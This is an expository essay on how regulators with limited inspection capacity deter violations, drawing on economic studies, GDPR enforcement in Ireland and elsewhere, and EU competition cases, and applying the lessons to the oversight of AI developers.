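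The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of missed audits before a firm stops complying. With one set of numbers, the limit is seven if the firm values next period's profit at half of today's. With similar numbers, it rises to 575 at 90% and 9,892 at 99%. Firms may start violating much earlier, and for firms that value future profit this highly, the limits are too large to be useful as forecasts. The proof also assumes that the inspector's capacity never changes and that a detected violation ends the relationship. The second assumption fits a regulator that removes a company from the market better than one that fines it and inspects again next year.

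### When another firm is fined

Fines can still change beliefs when violations are easy to see. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill reported its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, and inspectors visited about once a year. The regulator therefore usually knew about violations but seldom punished them. The mills committed 423 violations and received 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

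In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all mills in the same state. The fined mill's own reduction was slightly larger, at 67%, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the second year the reduction was about 27%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. One more inspection reduced violations, but by much less than one more fine.

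A $48,000 fine is small for a large mill, so the mills were probably reacting to what it showed about the regulator's willingness to punish. Shimshack and Ward, in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, later found that many plants already within their limits also cut their discharges after regulators fined another plant.

The evidence is limited to 24 fines. Regulators choose when to impose fines, so other changes in a state at the same time could account for part of the drop. Mills might also have begun to hide violations after seeing a neighbour fined. Shimshack and Ward compared reports made with and without an inspector present and found no sign of this. False reporting could also lead to prison sentences.

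Of Colorado's AI duties, the yearly chatbot report is the closest to the mills' situation, because a missing report is visible. A fine for failing to file one would show other operators that the attorney general acts on such failures. If a lender were fined for skipping the human review of a loan decision, other lenders would know only that the regulator had caught one of them, and would still be unsure how often it checks.

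Residual deterrence is deterrence that lasts after enforcement has ended. Dilmé and Garrett attribute it to the cost of starting inspections, such as hiring specialists and learning an industry. They cite the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which had to pay for a forensics laboratory, experts and equipment before it could pursue large companies over privacy in the late 2000s. In their model, each firm sees only past convictions. After a conviction, firms know that the regulator was recently inspecting and expect it to continue, because stopping would mean paying the start-up cost again later. Violations fall, but as time passes without another conviction, firms start to doubt that the regulator is still inspecting, and violations return to their usual level. If restarting costs nothing, a conviction has no lasting effect.

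People might instead overreact to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett point out that if firms overestimated the chance of an inspection after a conviction while the true chance stayed the same, fewer firms would offend and convictions would always fall. In their own model, convictions can become more frequent after a conviction because the regulator really is more likely to be inspecting. During a six-month police crackdown in the Georgetown area of Washington, arrests and fines rose sharply while crime fell modestly, and residents still believed the risk was higher a month after it ended.

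High start-up costs for inspections prolong deterrence after a conviction, but they also make the regulator slower to begin inspecting, so more firms violate in ordinary times. A long period of deterrence is therefore not necessarily a sign of a good regulator. Suppose a conviction is worth 10 to a regulator, inspecting costs it 0.5 per period, and it values the next period at 90% of the current one. In ordinary times, 5% of firms violate if there is no start-up cost, and 8.5% violate if the start-up cost is 2. An office that has to hire AI specialists before each new case pays this cost every time. Dilmé and Garrett suggest that keeping a research team that can turn quickly to new offences would reduce it.

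## Choosing whom to inspect when inspectors are few

A regulator that cannot afford more inspections can still choose which firms to inspect. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, showed that spreading inspections evenly can waste them, even when every firm is equally likely to break the rule. In their example, every taxpayer gains $100 from claiming a false deduction and pays $1,000 if caught. A tax office that audits 6% of returns at random creates an expected penalty of only $60, so everybody cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose surnames begin with A to M, their audit rate rises to 12% and their expected penalty to $120, and they stop cheating. People with surnames from N to Z keep cheating.

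The same reasoning applies to a regulator that oversees 100 AI developers and can carry out 10 inspections a year. Suppose that an inspection always finds any violation, and that a developer complies only if its chance of being inspected is at least 40%. The number that comply depends on how many developers the regulator says it will focus on.

| Developers in the announced group | Chance of inspection for each | Developers that comply |
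|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 30 | 33% | 0 |
| 25 | 40% | 25 |
| 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

A group of 25 gets the most developers to comply, but it leaves no room for error in estimating the chance of inspection they need. If they actually need a 45% chance, none of the 25 complies. With a group of 20, five fewer developers comply, but the policy still works if they need a chance as high as 50%.

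Lando and Shavell's general rule is based on the benefit to society per inspection. Let v(p) be the benefit of inspecting a group with probability p instead of leaving it alone. The best inspection rate, p*, maximizes v(p)/p. A regulator with too few inspectors to apply p* everywhere should apply it to as many firms as it can and ignore the rest. If it has enough inspectors to exceed p* everywhere, it should leave nobody out, although it may still inspect one group more often than another. It never needs to divide firms into more than two groups.

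Focusing inspections on fewer developers does not always help. Suppose 60 of the 100 developers would comply if they faced a 10% chance of inspection, and the other 40 only if they faced a 40% chance. If the regulator spreads ten inspections evenly, 60 developers comply, but if it focuses them on 25 developers, only those 25 comply. With 20 inspections, it could give 33 developers chosen at random a 40% chance of inspection and the rest a 10% chance, and about 73 would comply. Spreading inspections evenly is best when most developers have little to gain from a violation.

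Lando and Shavell add that focusing on one group works only if firms know about it and cannot easily leave the group. Taxpayers will not change their surnames to avoid an audit, but a developer might move a product into an affiliate that the regulator is not watching. The advantage of focusing also disappears if the regulator can hire inspectors at a constant cost. If it is worth paying for 10 inspections to make 25 developers comply, it is worth paying for 40 to make all 100 comply.

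### Moving the focus

A 2009 paper by Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer on the dynamics of deterrence proposed that enforcers concentrate on some targets first and move on to others once those comply. Kleiman explained the reasoning in a 2009 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. In his example, Al and Bob must each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. Now suppose the enforcer announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al complies, which leaves Bob facing certain punishment, so Bob complies too, and the enforcer has not had to punish or hire anyone.

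In Kleiman and Kilmer's setting, widespread compliance and widespread violation can both sustain themselves. This fits duties like Colorado's yearly chatbot report, because the attorney general can see who has not filed. Suppose there are 100 operators and the office can bring 10 cases a year. If no operator files, each has a 10% chance of facing a case and little reason to start filing. If only one operator fails to file, it is certain to face a case. The office could move operators from widespread violation to widespread compliance by publishing the order in which it will pursue missing reports. The first 10 on the list would file, which would make the next 10 certain targets, and so on.

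The method saves punishments, but it does not save inspections in the same way. When an inspector must visit a firm to learn whether it complies, a compliant firm takes as much inspection time as a violator. In the example with 100 developers, keeping 25 compliant takes all 10 inspections every year. If the regulator moved on to another 25, the first group could safely stop complying, unless most of the cost of complying came at the start.

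Firms that cannot comply also use up enforcement capacity. In *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) studied a government that can forcibly collect tax from a share α of taxpayers, each of whom has a probability q of being unable to pay. If the government publishes the order in which it will pursue taxpayers, then in a large population the threat of collection reaches only the first α/q of the list. For example, if the government can collect from 10% of taxpayers and one in five cannot pay, the threat reaches the top half of the list, and everyone below has no reason to pay. In their laboratory experiments, a priority order raised more money than random enforcement only when players received updates on their position as others paid.

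In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) then tested the idea on 13,432 people who were late with their property tax in Jesús María, a district of Lima. The district had limited capacity to garnish debtors' bank accounts, that is, to seize money from them. For a randomly chosen control group, it kept its usual policy of sending legal writs to most debtors and later garnishing mainly those who owed most. In the other group, it gave 400 people at a time a deadline of about six weeks, after which it would garnish their accounts if they hadn't paid. As people paid, it added others to the 400.

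The district carried out almost the same number of garnishments in both groups, 533 with the moving focus and 531 without. Over five months the moving focus brought in 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% after a correction for a few very large payments, and required about a third as many notices and writs. The gain is modest, and it came from a setting where the government already knew who owed what. People in the lowest priority group also became slightly less likely to pay after learning from the notices that they had no deadline.

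### Sorting firms by their record

Targeting firms by their past record may explain why they often comply more than expected penalties would warrant. The economist Winston Harrington proposed this in 1988 to account for firms' compliance with the rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). His scheme works as follows:

1. The regulator puts each firm in a lenient or a strict group. It inspects the strict group more often and fines its members more.
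2. If an inspector finds a violation in the lenient group, the regulator moves the firm to the strict group.
3. If an inspector finds a firm in the strict group complying, the regulator returns it to the lenient group with some fixed probability.
4. A firm in the strict group therefore complies partly to avoid the fine and partly to get out.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this scheme in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Inspectors visit 20% of firms in the lenient group, where the fine is 50, and 50% of firms in the strict group, where it is 300. A strict-group firm that inspectors find compliant has a 90% chance of moving to the lenient group. Complying costs 200 per period, and a firm values earnings in the next period at 90% of earnings in the current one.

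The expected penalty in the strict group is 150, which is less than the 200 that compliance costs, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. Violating forever would cost it an average of 150 per period, worth 1,500 today. Complying until its release and violating only while in the lenient group would cost it about 877 today. Economists call the extra incentive to comply that comes from the prospect of release "enforcement leverage".

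A firm that follows the cheaper plan spends 69% of its time in the lenient group, where it violates, and 31% in the strict group, where it complies. The regulator inspects 29% of firms per period on average. If it inspected every firm at that rate and fined each violator 300, the expected penalty would be 88 and no firm would comply. The scheme therefore improves on uniform inspection, but most firms still violate at any given time.

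Keeping firms in the strict group longer does not solve this. If the chance of release fell from 90% to 10%, firms that kept complying while in the group would spend 80% of their time there. But release would be so unlikely that a firm with a compliance cost of 200 would do better to violate in both groups.

When Cason and Gangadharan tried the scheme on 114 students at Purdue University, behaviour moved in the predicted direction but less sharply. With a 90% chance of release, students complied 11% of the time in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one, where the model predicts 0% and 100%. With a 10% chance of release, compliance in the strict group fell to 51%, where the model predicts 0%. The students made more mistakes when a mistake cost them little. Cason and Gangadharan also cite a study of American pulp and paper firms by Helland, who found that inspectors visited violators more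 often for one or two quarters after catching them.

Critics have questioned whether a regulator could set up such a scheme well. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. In the example, a firm with a compliance cost of 375 would violate in both groups no matter how likely it was to be released. Cason and Gangadharan note that a regulator can cut violations much further by adding a third group for habitual offenders that no firm can leave. But if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up there.

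*Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers a different explanation of the puzzle, using a model in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A regulator might ignore a large AI company's late report on one product, for example, if the company fixed a more dangerous fault in another. Outsiders could not easily tell such a bargain from favouritism.

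The EPA takes plants' past violations into account when it enforces the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. It designates serious repeat offenders as high-priority violators and exposes them to larger fines. In a 2020 article, *Escalation of Scrutiny*, the economists Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated the effect of this policy using a model in which plants decide when to invest in pollution controls, knowing that their record affects how the regulator will treat them. When they simulated a regulator that ignored past records, with fines held constant, pollution damage rose by 164%. The estimate depends on the model, since the policy was never actually removed, but it suggests that a regulator with limited fines can gain a great deal by making them depend on a firm's history in a way that firms can foresee.

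### Escalating sanctions

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator use a firm's response to decide how severely to treat a known violation, whereas Harrington's regulator uses a firm's record to decide how often to inspect it. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and the suspension or loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the firm resists and moves back down when it cooperates. The EU's AI Office also has an order of escalation.

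Persuasion costs far less than a court case, so a regulator that settles most problems at the base of the pyramid can handle more of them. This depends on firms believing that the regulator will move up to harsher penalties when it has to. Firms may ignore the advice of a regulator that has never taken away a licence or has no power to do so.

The pyramid also needs repeated contact. If a regulator inspects one firm in ten each year at random, a firm waits an average of 20 years for its second inspection, so the regulator has to follow up its first finding with extra visits. A firm also faces almost no penalty for a first violation, as under Colorado's 60-day correction period, so it can wait until the regulator catches it before complying.

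### Announced crackdowns and surprise checks

If inspectors always focus on the same group, everyone else can break the rules without being inspected. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) studies an alternative where the police concentrate on an arbitrary group and tell its members in advance. In its example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they check people at random, all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If they instead check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each type, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes commit a crime.

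The Belgian police did something similar on the roads of East Flanders. They announced some of their radar checks, planned them at least a month ahead and rotated them almost mechanically among roads and times. Eeckhout and colleagues analysed checks from 2000 to 2003 that covered 6.5 million cars and produced 206,146 speeding tickets. On one highway, a driver had a 24% to 30% chance of passing a working radar during an announced check and about a 1% to 2% chance on a day without announcements. They compared how many people sped in the two situations and estimated that the value of the lives saved by extra enforcement would be close to its cost, so the police had roughly the right budget.

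The checks still worked after they were announced because drivers had no good way to avoid them. Slowing down by 20 km/h on a 40-kilometre stretch added about three minutes, while the country roads had lower speed limits and traffic lights. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, where drunk drivers could avoid checkpoints, police ran a crackdown without officially announcing it, and an experiment randomised how often and where they set up checkpoints. Accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*, which attributes the success partly to drivers' difficulty in predicting where the next checkpoint would be. A later paper on the experiment, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), argues that offenders take time to learn about enforcement, and that police can use that time to intervene intensively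 where it does most good.

Polluters who know when checks will happen can avoid them by changing when they pollute. Many American air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on dates that the EPA publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used daily satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days, and found that it was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was widest when a city risked breaching the federal standard, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to time the reductions. The average difference is small, but it covers whole areas, including traffic and many other sources with no reason to respond to the schedule.

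It would therefore make sense for an AI regulator to announce which developers are in the group it is focusing on and how likely an inspection is, but not when it will happen or what it will cover. A developer that knew the day of a test could tighten its model's safeguards for that day and loosen them afterwards. The regulator of 100 developers could divide them into four groups of 25 and focus on one group each year. About 25 would comply in any year, no more than if the focus never changed, but developers might keep some of what they had set up, such as a testing team, after their year ended.

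### Discretion or rules

All these schemes require the regulator to follow a policy that firms can predict, which limits inspectors' freedom to act on what they know. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the value of that freedom. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly selected group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random rather than choose where to send inspectors. Its own teams of an engineer and a scientist made these visits, according to a project summary of the same name by the research centre J-PAL.

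Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. On its own, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chose plants, and concluded that its chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

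Theory suggests that discretion helps to the extent that inspectors know something a rule would ignore. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that checks claims, such as applications for benefits, and sets an audit rate for each type of claim. Under the paper's assumptions, an agency that adjusts those rates after seeing all the claims does no better than one that fixes them beforehand. The agency in the model knows nothing about an applicant beyond the claim, while the inspectors in Gujarat had some idea of which plants were dirty.

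Inspectors can also use discretion to pursue the worst violations. Lemos and Stein (2010) call the effect a "cascaded retreat", in which firms avoid being among the worst because only the worst attract attention. Colorado's stated enforcement priorities could work this way, although a firm whose violations do not stand out would have little to fear.

### Developers without a record

A new AI developer has no history of inspections, fines or complaints, so a regulator that targets by record must decide which group to put it in. If newcomers start in the lenient group, each can violate the rules until its first inspection. At the 20% inspection rate in Harrington's example, that takes five periods on average, and a startup may have released several models or closed down by then. If newcomers start in the strict group, young companies face the most inspections only because they are new. A developer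 with a bad record could also form a new company to get a clean record.

Records accumulate slowly when inspectors are few. If the regulator of 100 developers chose 10 at random each year, about 59 would still not have been inspected after five years. For those, it would have to rely on other signs of risk, such as computing power, number of users or the type of decision a system helps to make. Size is the easiest of these to observe, and the harm from one violation is probably greater when more people use the product.

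Suppose five of the 100 developers serve most users. Inspecting all five every year would use half of the regulator's capacity and leave five inspections for the other 95, a chance of about 5% each, which would deter none of them. But if a 40% chance of inspection is also enough to deter the large developers, the regulator could make surprise inspections of two of the five, chosen at random, and use the remaining eight inspections to give 20 smaller developers the same chance.

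That would still leave 75 developers unwatched, and they would know it because the regulator has to announce the group. If the regulator redrew the 20 at random each year, a small developer would have a 69% chance of being chosen at least once in five years. This would matter most for duties that a developer cannot fulfil at short notice, such as keeping records of how it trained a model.

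## Data protection: large fines, slow cases and many unexamined firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018. It applies to almost anyone who keeps data about people, from a local sports club to Google. Authorities can fine serious violators up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Before the GDPR, large data companies faced fines often smaller than the pay of one entry-level engineer, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), which predicted that executives would stop treating privacy violations "as parking tickets". The law comes close to the policy Becker thought efficient, with very large fines and few inspections.

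### Why most large cases go to Ireland

Each member state has its own data protection authority. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU office leads the case, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities can object to the draft. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, settles the dispute.

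Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X all have their main EU offices in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the large technology cases. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that the DPC has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, by the law firm DLA Piper's count.

The one-stop shop spares a company from answering to some thirty authorities, but it also makes enforcement against the biggest platforms depend on what one small country, Ireland, spends. The DPC had €29.12 million and 295 staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Other authorities can add to its work without paying for it. In December 2022 the EDPB ordered it to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp handle sensitive data. The DPC sued, arguing that the board had no such power, and the EU's General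 Court rejected its case in January 2025.

Critics have long suspected Ireland of going easy on companies that employ many people there. Its large fines weaken a simple version of that claim, but other authorities are partly responsible for them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission proposed no fine in its draft decision on Meta, and it imposed its largest, €1.2 billion in 2023, after the European Data Protection Board instructed it to fine the company.

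### A complaint about Spotify

Cases can be slow outside Ireland too. On 18 January 2019 noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy complaints across Europe, complained that the music service Spotify did not give users all the information about their data that the law requires. It filed in Austria, but the case went to Sweden because Spotify has its main EU office there, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The Swedish authority opened its investigation on 11 June 2019, according to the database Digital Policy Alert, and combined noyb's complaint with one from the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. noyb sued the authority for inactivity while waiting for a decision, according to EDRi's *Spotify gets fine of € 5 Million for GDPR violations*.

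On 12 June 2023, four years after the investigation began, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. The authority (2023) found that Spotify had given people incomplete information about its use of their data and, until May 2022, had by default described the data in its technical log files only in English. Spotify went to court, but an appeal court confirmed on 3 June 2025 that it must pay, according to the trade site PPC Land.

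More than six years passed between noyb's complaint and that judgment. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine paid after that delay is worth about 54% of its face value.

The EU has adopted a regulation to speed up the authorities' part of such cases. It applies from April 2027 and gives a lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Under these limits, the Swedish authority would have had to propose a decision by about September 2021. The EDPB spent part of 2025 planning how to implement the regulation, according to its *Clarity in action* (2026). But the regulation does not shorten appeals in national courts, which are holding up most of the money from Irish fines.

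### Fines imposed and fines collected

The DPC's *Fines* lists its GDPR fines and the status of each. As of the update on 20 April 2026, the list had 35 entries totalling €4.04 billion. The table groups them by status.

| Status in April 2026 | Entries | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Under appeal by a technology company | 11 | €4,017.5 million |
| Under appeal by a government department | 1 | €0.55 million |
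| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.13 million |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has collected 60% of its fines by number but 0.5% by value. Slane Credit Union paid €5,000 and MOVE Ireland, a charity, paid €1,500. Meta paid €17 million in one case, but it and its subsidiary WhatsApp are appealing eight others, with fines totalling €2.83 billion.

The companies can lawfully hold on to this money because in Ireland a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal postpones that. The appeals are slow partly because the courts are still settling basic questions. LinkedIn appealed a €310 million fine in November 2024. A year later, the High Court held a three-day hearing on preliminary points, such as how closely a court should review the DPC's decisions and whether a company may bring new evidence. WhatsApp's €225 million fine dates from August 2021 and was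 still under appeal in April 2026. Courts may reduce or cancel some fines, so the €4.04 billion is an upper limit on what companies will pay.

For TikTok, an order may matter more than the fine. In April 2025 the DPC fined it €530 million because its staff in China could access European users' data, and ordered it to make these transfers lawful within six months or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. It had an interest in making the cost sound high, but if the estimate is right, complying costs more than the fine, so only the order could deter it. In November 2025 the court suspended the order until the appeal is over, on condition that TikTok tell users more about the transfers. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the DPC's challenge to that suspension.

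### The firms nobody examines

National authorities across Europe imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to the EDPB. They registered 414 new cross-border cases and reached 572 final decisions through the one-stop shop. The law firm CMS (2026), which keeps its own database, had counted 2,685 fines worth about €6.11 billion by March 2026, an average of €2.3 million.

For most organisations, a fine is very unlikely. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, counted 493 GDPR fines in 2022 against 36.7 million organisations in the EU, or about one for every 74,000. At CMS's average fine, the expected penalty that year was about €31 per organisation. This figure overstates the risk to an ordinary firm, because nine entries on the Irish list, each above €200 million, make up almost two-thirds of the total value. Without them, it falls to about €11.

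Park and Hastings also infer from the number of fines that 87% of organisations comply. But a count of fines cannot measure compliance.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45%, and closed 11,734. Cases include requests for advice as well as complaints. The DPC notes that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes them longer and more complicated. Its budget rose by about €1 million, less than 4%. It completed four large-scale inquiries during the year, and all four ended in a fine. That is about one fine for every 2,900 cases closed. Three of the four fines went to public bodies.

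The great majority of cases end without a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that an authority need not sanction every violation it finds. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told other authorities of 163 cross-border complaints it had settled amicably in 2025. It also tries to prevent violations by meeting and advising organisations. Of its 1,222 supervisory contacts that year, 498 were with multinational technology companies and 127 with all other private firms, including banks. A small AI developer in Ireland will probably not hear from the DPC unless somebody complains.

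The authorities sometimes check organisations without waiting for a complaint. In 2025, 32 of them asked 764 organisations how they handle requests to delete personal data, according to the EDPB. The resulting report made non-binding recommendations. Such sweeps reach firms that complaints would miss, but 764 organisations out of tens of millions are too few to make an ordinary firm expect a check.

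### Changes without a fine

These numbers support the common criticism that the GDPR is under-enforced. Defenders reply that many firms changed their practices without being fined, and research on websites partly confirms this.

Websites use outside technology vendors for advertising, audience measurement and other services, and many of these vendors collect visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 top websites. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that websites cut the number of vendors they used for EU residents by 15% in the first week of the GDPR. No authority had yet imposed a GDPR fine, so the websites were acting on expectations.

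By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, and it lasted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. This would fit websites first fearing strict enforcement and then seeing little of it, but websites may also have lawfully brought vendors back after arranging proper consent. The study measures the effect of the law's arrival, so it cannot show how much of the later pattern came from enforcement.

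The law also helped large vendors. When websites cut back on vendors, they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Facebook and Google gained share. This effect had also faded by the end of the year.

The GDPR appears to have reduced online tracking mainly for users in the EU. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) used American users of non-EU publishers as its comparison group. It found that the law reduced the number of trackers EU users encountered by about 2.9 on EU publishers and about 1.9 on other publishers. American users of EU publishers saw no significant change. The GDPR covers companies established in the EU wherever their visitors live, so these publishers may not have fully complied for American visitors, whose treatment European regulators and complainants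 were unlikely to check.

Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior*, estimated that after 18 months the GDPR had cut weekly visits by 21% at the smallest tenth of the websites they studied and by 9% at the largest tenth. The losses kept growing while authorities brought their first cases, but too much else was happening for the study to attribute them to enforcement. The study also measured what visitors did, which is weak evidence of whether a website obeyed the law.

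Smaller organisations also had more trouble complying. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes interviews with 12 practitioners, who said compliance seemed "reasonable and doable" at large organisations but risked overwhelming small ones. It also describes a study of 15 British technology startups that often misdirected their efforts to comply. Both samples are tiny, but they suggest that small firms may break the rules because they are confused about them, and the threat of a fine does little to reduce that confusion.

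Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, came closer to measuring the effect of an authority's resources by analysing the privacy policies of a large sample of German firms. The GDPR requires a policy to disclose certain facts, which an inspector can easily check, and to be easy to understand, which is a matter of judgment. After 2018 the firms disclosed more, but their policies did not become more readable. Where the authority had a larger budget, firms wrote more readable policies but disclosed no more than elsewhere. This fits the inspection game, because firms meet the easily checked duty anyway, while extra inspectors make them more likely to meet the one that requires judgment. Better-funded authorities may differ in other ways, though, so the budget may not be the whole cause.

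A fine against one firm can also change what others do. The evidence comes mainly from cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. The law requires refusing to be as easy as accepting, and anyone can see whether a banner has a reject button. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Among sites that showed a banner throughout the period, the share with a reject button rose from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024.

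The French regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow them. Neither step produced a visible jump in reject buttons. At the end of 2021 the CNIL sanctioned Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, 16% more French websites had a reject button, and another 22% added one by September. These percentages come from a French sample with only 81 sites that showed a banner throughout. Some sites added the button only after Google announced its own redesign in April, so they may have been copying Google instead of fearing the CNIL.

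Dimova and colleagues found that compliance across countries correlated moderately with the number of cookie cases an authority had brought (0.42) and more strongly with whether it had published guidance (0.62). Neither correlation shows that the authorities caused the difference. Denmark had the highest share of reject buttons in 2024, at 61%, with 15 cases and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases, perhaps because its websites followed changes made elsewhere. One co-author works at the CNIL, which has an interest in the finding that regulators matter.

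Complaints can have a similar effect without a regulator. In May 2021 noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that used the same company's banner software, and 42% of them had fixed the problem by August. noyb could do this with little work because a computer can scan thousands of websites for a missing button.

Companies may also fear costs other than the fine. *GDPR* (2024), a study of how employees experienced the law, cites research in which share prices fell by about 1% within three days of a GDPR fine, a loss far larger than the fine. Whether such losses last is disputed, and startups without traded shares don't face them. However, surveys of small-business associations found that news of fines got their members' attention.

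The GDPR therefore changed conduct well beyond the few firms that authorities fined, as its defenders say. But six years after it took effect, more than two-thirds of the cookie banners in the sample still had no reject button, a violation any visitor can see. Compliance is probably lower where nobody outside the company can check.

### AI developers

An AI developer's use of personal data for training is one of those hidden activities. The best-known case became public because the product revealed the data. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs taken from the internet. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) explains that when people asked Clearview to delete their pictures, it could not find all the photographs of a given person because it had never labelled them. Several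 regulators fined the company in 2022. The CNIL fined it €20 million, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the accompanying order.

No European authority has reported collecting a fine from Clearview. The company has no EU office and maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it, so authorities cannot collect from it in Europe, however much it earns at home. Because it has no EU office, it also had no lead authority under the GDPR's one-stop shop, so any national authority could act, and several did. The Dutch authority, which fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

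Italy's authority, the Garante, got quick results from OpenAI by threatening its access to the market. On 30 March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, added an age check and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante did not issue its €15 million fine until December 2024, and OpenAI contested it. The Garante could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI had no main office in the EU. The company has since set up its European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's DPC now leads the oversight of its continuing conduct.

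The DPC has also got a quick result by going to court. In August 2024 it asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI. X agreed within days to suspend its use of the disputed data. The agreement did not settle whether the training had been lawful, and in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of European data to train AI models.

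In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened another large-scale inquiry into X, also concerning Grok, bringing its active total for the company to five, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). The DPC completed four large-scale inquiries in all of 2025, only one of which concerned a technology company.

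## Competition law: long cases and unreviewed mergers

Several companies that Ireland's DPC investigates also face competition cases in the European Union. The European Commission runs the largest cases itself, so they do not go through the one-stop shop, but the longest have still lasted more than a decade. Competition authorities never examine most mergers, because the law does not require companies to report small ones.

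### From complaint to final judgment

The Google Android case concerned the terms on which phone makers could use Google's apps. Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store, Google's app store, also had to install Google Search and, later, the Chrome browser. They had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission concluded that Google used these terms to protect its dominance in search. The dates come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026).

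| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2011 at the latest | Google ties Google Search to the Play Store |
| 25 March 2013 | FairSearch, an industry association, complains to the Commission |
| 15 April 2015 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 18 July 2018 | The Commission fines Google €4.343 billion |
| 14 September 2022 | The General Court rejects one part of the decision and cuts the fine to €4.125 billion |
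| 2 July 2026 | The Court of Justice dismisses Google's appeal |

The case took more than 13 years, almost eight of them in the courts. The fine came at least seven and a half years after the conduct began. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that delay cut the fine's value roughly in half.

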